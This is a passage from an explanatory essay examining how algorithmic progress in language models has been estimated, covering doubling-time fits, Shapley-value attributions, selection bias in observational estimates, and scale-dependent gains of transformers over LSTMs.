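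Ho and colleagues also tested other ways of measuring training data. When they counted every token the network saw, including repeats, the doubling time was 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22.0. When they also assumed a single pass over the data wherever a paper didn't report the number, it was 1.7 months, with an interval that included declining efficiency. They kept corpus size as their measure partly because repeated passes bring diminishing returns, and some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes.

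### Splitting one improvement among several causes

Ho and colleagues also used the fitted formula to divide the improvement from one model to another among four causes: more parameters, more text, better use of parameters and better use of text. The shares depend on the order in which the causes are counted, so they used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every possible order.

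The 2010 figures from Mikolov and colleagues make a small example:

| Bits saved | If it comes first | If it comes second | Shapley value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger corpus | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Recurrent network | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 37% |

Two causes can be added in two orders, and four causes in 24. Each cause's contribution, averaged over the orders, always adds up to the whole improvement, but averaging is a convention for dividing the part that appears only when both changes are present. Whether that part exists can depend on the unit. In perplexity instead of bits, the larger corpus saves 115 points and the network 65 in either order, so there is no such part to divide. Ho and colleagues split the fall in perplexity.

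For the step from a recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, they report these shares:

| Cause | Preprint | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| More text | 46.5% | 40.4% |
| More parameters | 12.7% | 16.9% |
| Better use of text | 35.9% | 43.8% |
| Better use of parameters | 4.9% | about 0% |

Scale therefore accounts for a little under 60% in both versions. Ho and colleagues call the final shares illustrative, because they come from single best-fit values without intervals.

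The paper doesn't name the two models, but we can guess their training corpora from its numbers. If both networks had trained on the Penn Treebank, extra text could not have contributed anything. The first network's score is almost certainly from the Penn Treebank, since WikiText did not exist in 2012, and the network may well be the topic network of Mikolov and Zweig. The LSTM seems to have trained on WikiText-103, because the paper gives extra text a share of exactly zero in the next step, from this LSTM to a 2018 transformer trained on that corpus.

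The fitted coefficients support this. Going from 929,000 words to about 100 million lowers the logarithm of the data term by 4.68 × 0.030, or 0.140, and four years of progress lower it by 4 × 0.038, or 0.152. Their ratio is 0.92, the same as the ratio of 40.4% to 43.8%. The preprint's coefficients also reproduce the preprint's ratio.

The split in this calculation also depends little on the LSTM. The formula gives the same share to better use of text for any two models published four years apart on these corpora, even if the 2016 model had been a simple recurrent network or a badly tuned LSTM. The other large share is the estimated effect of a hundredfold larger corpus, calculated with an exponent fitted mainly to other models. When Ho and colleagues corrected their data, that exponent fell from 0.040 to 0.030, and better use of text replaced more text as the largest cause.

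Some of the estimated improvement in algorithms may come from better training text. If a 2016 corpus is cleaner than a 2012 corpus of the same size, or closer to the test set, the later model gets a lower loss from the same number of words, and the difference is counted in the formula as an improvement in algorithms. Ho and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer whose perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59, a drop of 0.56 bits, when Wikipedia and other high-quality sources were included in its training text without increasing the total. That is nearly four years of progress at their estimated rate.

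### Separating trends that rise together

Between 2012 and 2023, compute and algorithms improved at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects by fitting a model to published results. Suppose loss falls by 0.3 bits a year while compute doubles twice a year. If each doubling lowers loss by 0.1 bits, compute accounts for 0.2 bits and algorithms for the other 0.1, which is equivalent to one doubling of compute a year. If each doubling lowers loss by only 0.05 bits, algorithms account for 0.2 bits, which is equivalent to four doublings. Halving the assumed effect of each doubling therefore raises the estimated yearly efficiency gain from 2-fold to 16-fold for the same scores.

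Models that depart from the trend, such as a small recent one or a large old one, can help separate the effects of algorithms and scale, but only if their builders chose the sizes for reasons unrelated to how good their algorithms were. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they probably did not. In any given year, some laboratories have better algorithms than others, but the formula assigns them all the same efficiency. A laboratory also decides how much text to use after seeing how well its algorithms work in small experiments.

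The bias can go either way. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most text, the fit attributes part of the gain from their algorithms to the text, so it overestimates the value of text and underestimates algorithmic progress. If laboratories with weaker algorithms compensate by using more text, the errors are reversed. Whitfill proves this for a simplified model in which network size is not a limit and the loss has no floor. The proof assumes that corpora grew over time, that more text helps, that algorithms improved, and that the compensation was not extreme.

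Whitfill also ran simulations with the real corpus sizes and dates, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when skill and corpus size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the size of these errors depends on how much the simulation assumes laboratories differ.

The claim that progress may be overstated about ninefold has a different basis. In controlled experiments on transformers, where the algorithm stays fixed, the exponent for text is about 0.37, whereas the preprint's fit gave 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the yearly term divided by this exponent, an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. With the final version's exponent of 0.030, the overstatement would be about twelvefold. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument and says the two exponents could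 differ for many other reasons.

One such reason is that the experiments that gave 0.37 included a floor in the formula. Their exponent describes only the loss above that floor, which shrinks much faster in percentage terms than the total, whereas Ho and colleagues fitted the total. Hestness and colleagues offer a fairer comparison for this period, because they fitted the total loss of LSTMs in controlled experiments. They got 0.066, which suggests an overstatement of less than twofold relative to 0.04, though the comparison isn't exact because their networks grew along with the corpus.

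Ho and colleagues offered another explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range largely too narrow to distinguish steep scaling laws from shallow ones. They also tried adding a floor and got nearly the same exponents and a doubling time of 5.4 months. This check is weak because the fit put the floor for WikiText-103 at zero, which cannot be right for English text.

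For the early LSTMs, even the direction of the bias is unclear. The Penn Treebank fixed the amount of text, but researchers chose the size of the network, so the same argument applies to parameters. In 2014 dropout made large networks worth training, so better methods coincided with more parameters, which would make the estimate of progress too low. By 2017 better-tuned networks were getting better results with a third of the parameters, which would make the estimate too high.

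*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. It combines scores from 38 tests into a single ability scale for 179 recent models, then estimates the effect of compute within three families of Llama models, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. With that effect held fixed, the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about 6-fold a year, but estimates based on the individual families ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold. The method removes one source of confusion, but its result depends on only a few families. It also can't be used to estimate the rate before 2017, since all the models are much newer.

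### Gains that grow with compute

All these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025; figures here are from the 2026 revision), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption by training old and new designs on the same web text. Their LSTMs had one layer and up to 20.5 million parameters, with settings mostly from Melis and colleagues, and their transformers had up to 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate the same way for every design.

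For each design they traced the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, C, and fitted a curve with a floor of 1.9 nats per token:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

The transformer's curve is steeper, so its lead grows with compute. At a loss of 5.3 nats, a perplexity of about 200 per token, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 4.4 nats, a perplexity of about 81, it needed 29 times as much. The compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on compute, and here it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

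The figure of 29 probably relies on extending the LSTM's curve beyond the models tested. By the formula, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach 4.4 nats, but the largest LSTM in the experiment, at 40 tokens per parameter, would have used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Most other changes gave a gain that stayed roughly constant across scales. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements of the transformer, including its activation function and the way it encodes word positions, the scaling exponent barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. The gains from the four refinements, tested one at a time, multiply to 3.55-fold, but together the refinements gave only a 1.33-fold gain. Goodman had found similar overlap among refinements of n-gram models.

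To compare their results with the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of leading models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of this gain, or 88% when combined with a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. Ho and colleagues had extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but noted that they did not directly observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

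Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they expect from hardware. Many early neural models were about this small. The large LSTM of 2014 used roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on the Penn Treebank, and the 2013 recurrent network on the One Billion Word Benchmark used about 10¹⁷. A single yearly rate, fitted mostly to later and larger models, would therefore overstate the efficiency gain for such networks, because gains that large appear only at much larger scales.

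A single algorithm can also look like a series of inventions if its advantage grows with scale. Suppose nobody improves the transformer for ten years, but the compute spent on leading models quadruples every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM of the same period, but not at all when measured against the first transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes the error as mistaking one algorithm's growing advantage for the arrival of new algorithms.

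The extrapolation is fragile, though. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the 2024 estimate. The fitted curves have little statistical error, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Removing dropout alone improved one of their LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. Poor tuning is a serious concern because retuning took a standard LSTM from last place to first on the Penn Treebank.

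The two papers also differ on how much the transformer improved efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, and compare this with a 60-fold gain they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper only quotes a figure of 61, from earlier work on English–French translation. Its own estimate was 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. This estimate hardly varied with scale because the formula used the same exponents for every design. The table of prediction errors in the final version supports Gundlach and colleagues on this point, because a variant that gave transformers their own exponents predicted left-out models slightly better than the preferred formula at every setting.

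Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, has since accepted much of the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho writes that the existing estimates rest on limited data and "dubious statistical assumptions", and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change some results by close to a factor of ten. Ho adds that most of the measured progress might come from better data, and much of the efficiency gain might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales.

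None of this work measures how much recurrent networks improved before 2017. Gundlach and colleagues started from an LSTM design already available in 2012 and did not test the inventions that led to it. Hestness and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, so gains within the recurrent family may be roughly the same at every scale, which would make a single rate less misleading. But an eight-month doubling time implies an 8- to 23-fold gain over the two to three years between the 2013 recurrent network and the 2016 LSTM. The direct calculation on the One Billion Word Benchmark, at the best perplexity the older network reached, gave a gain near 1 and at most about 7.
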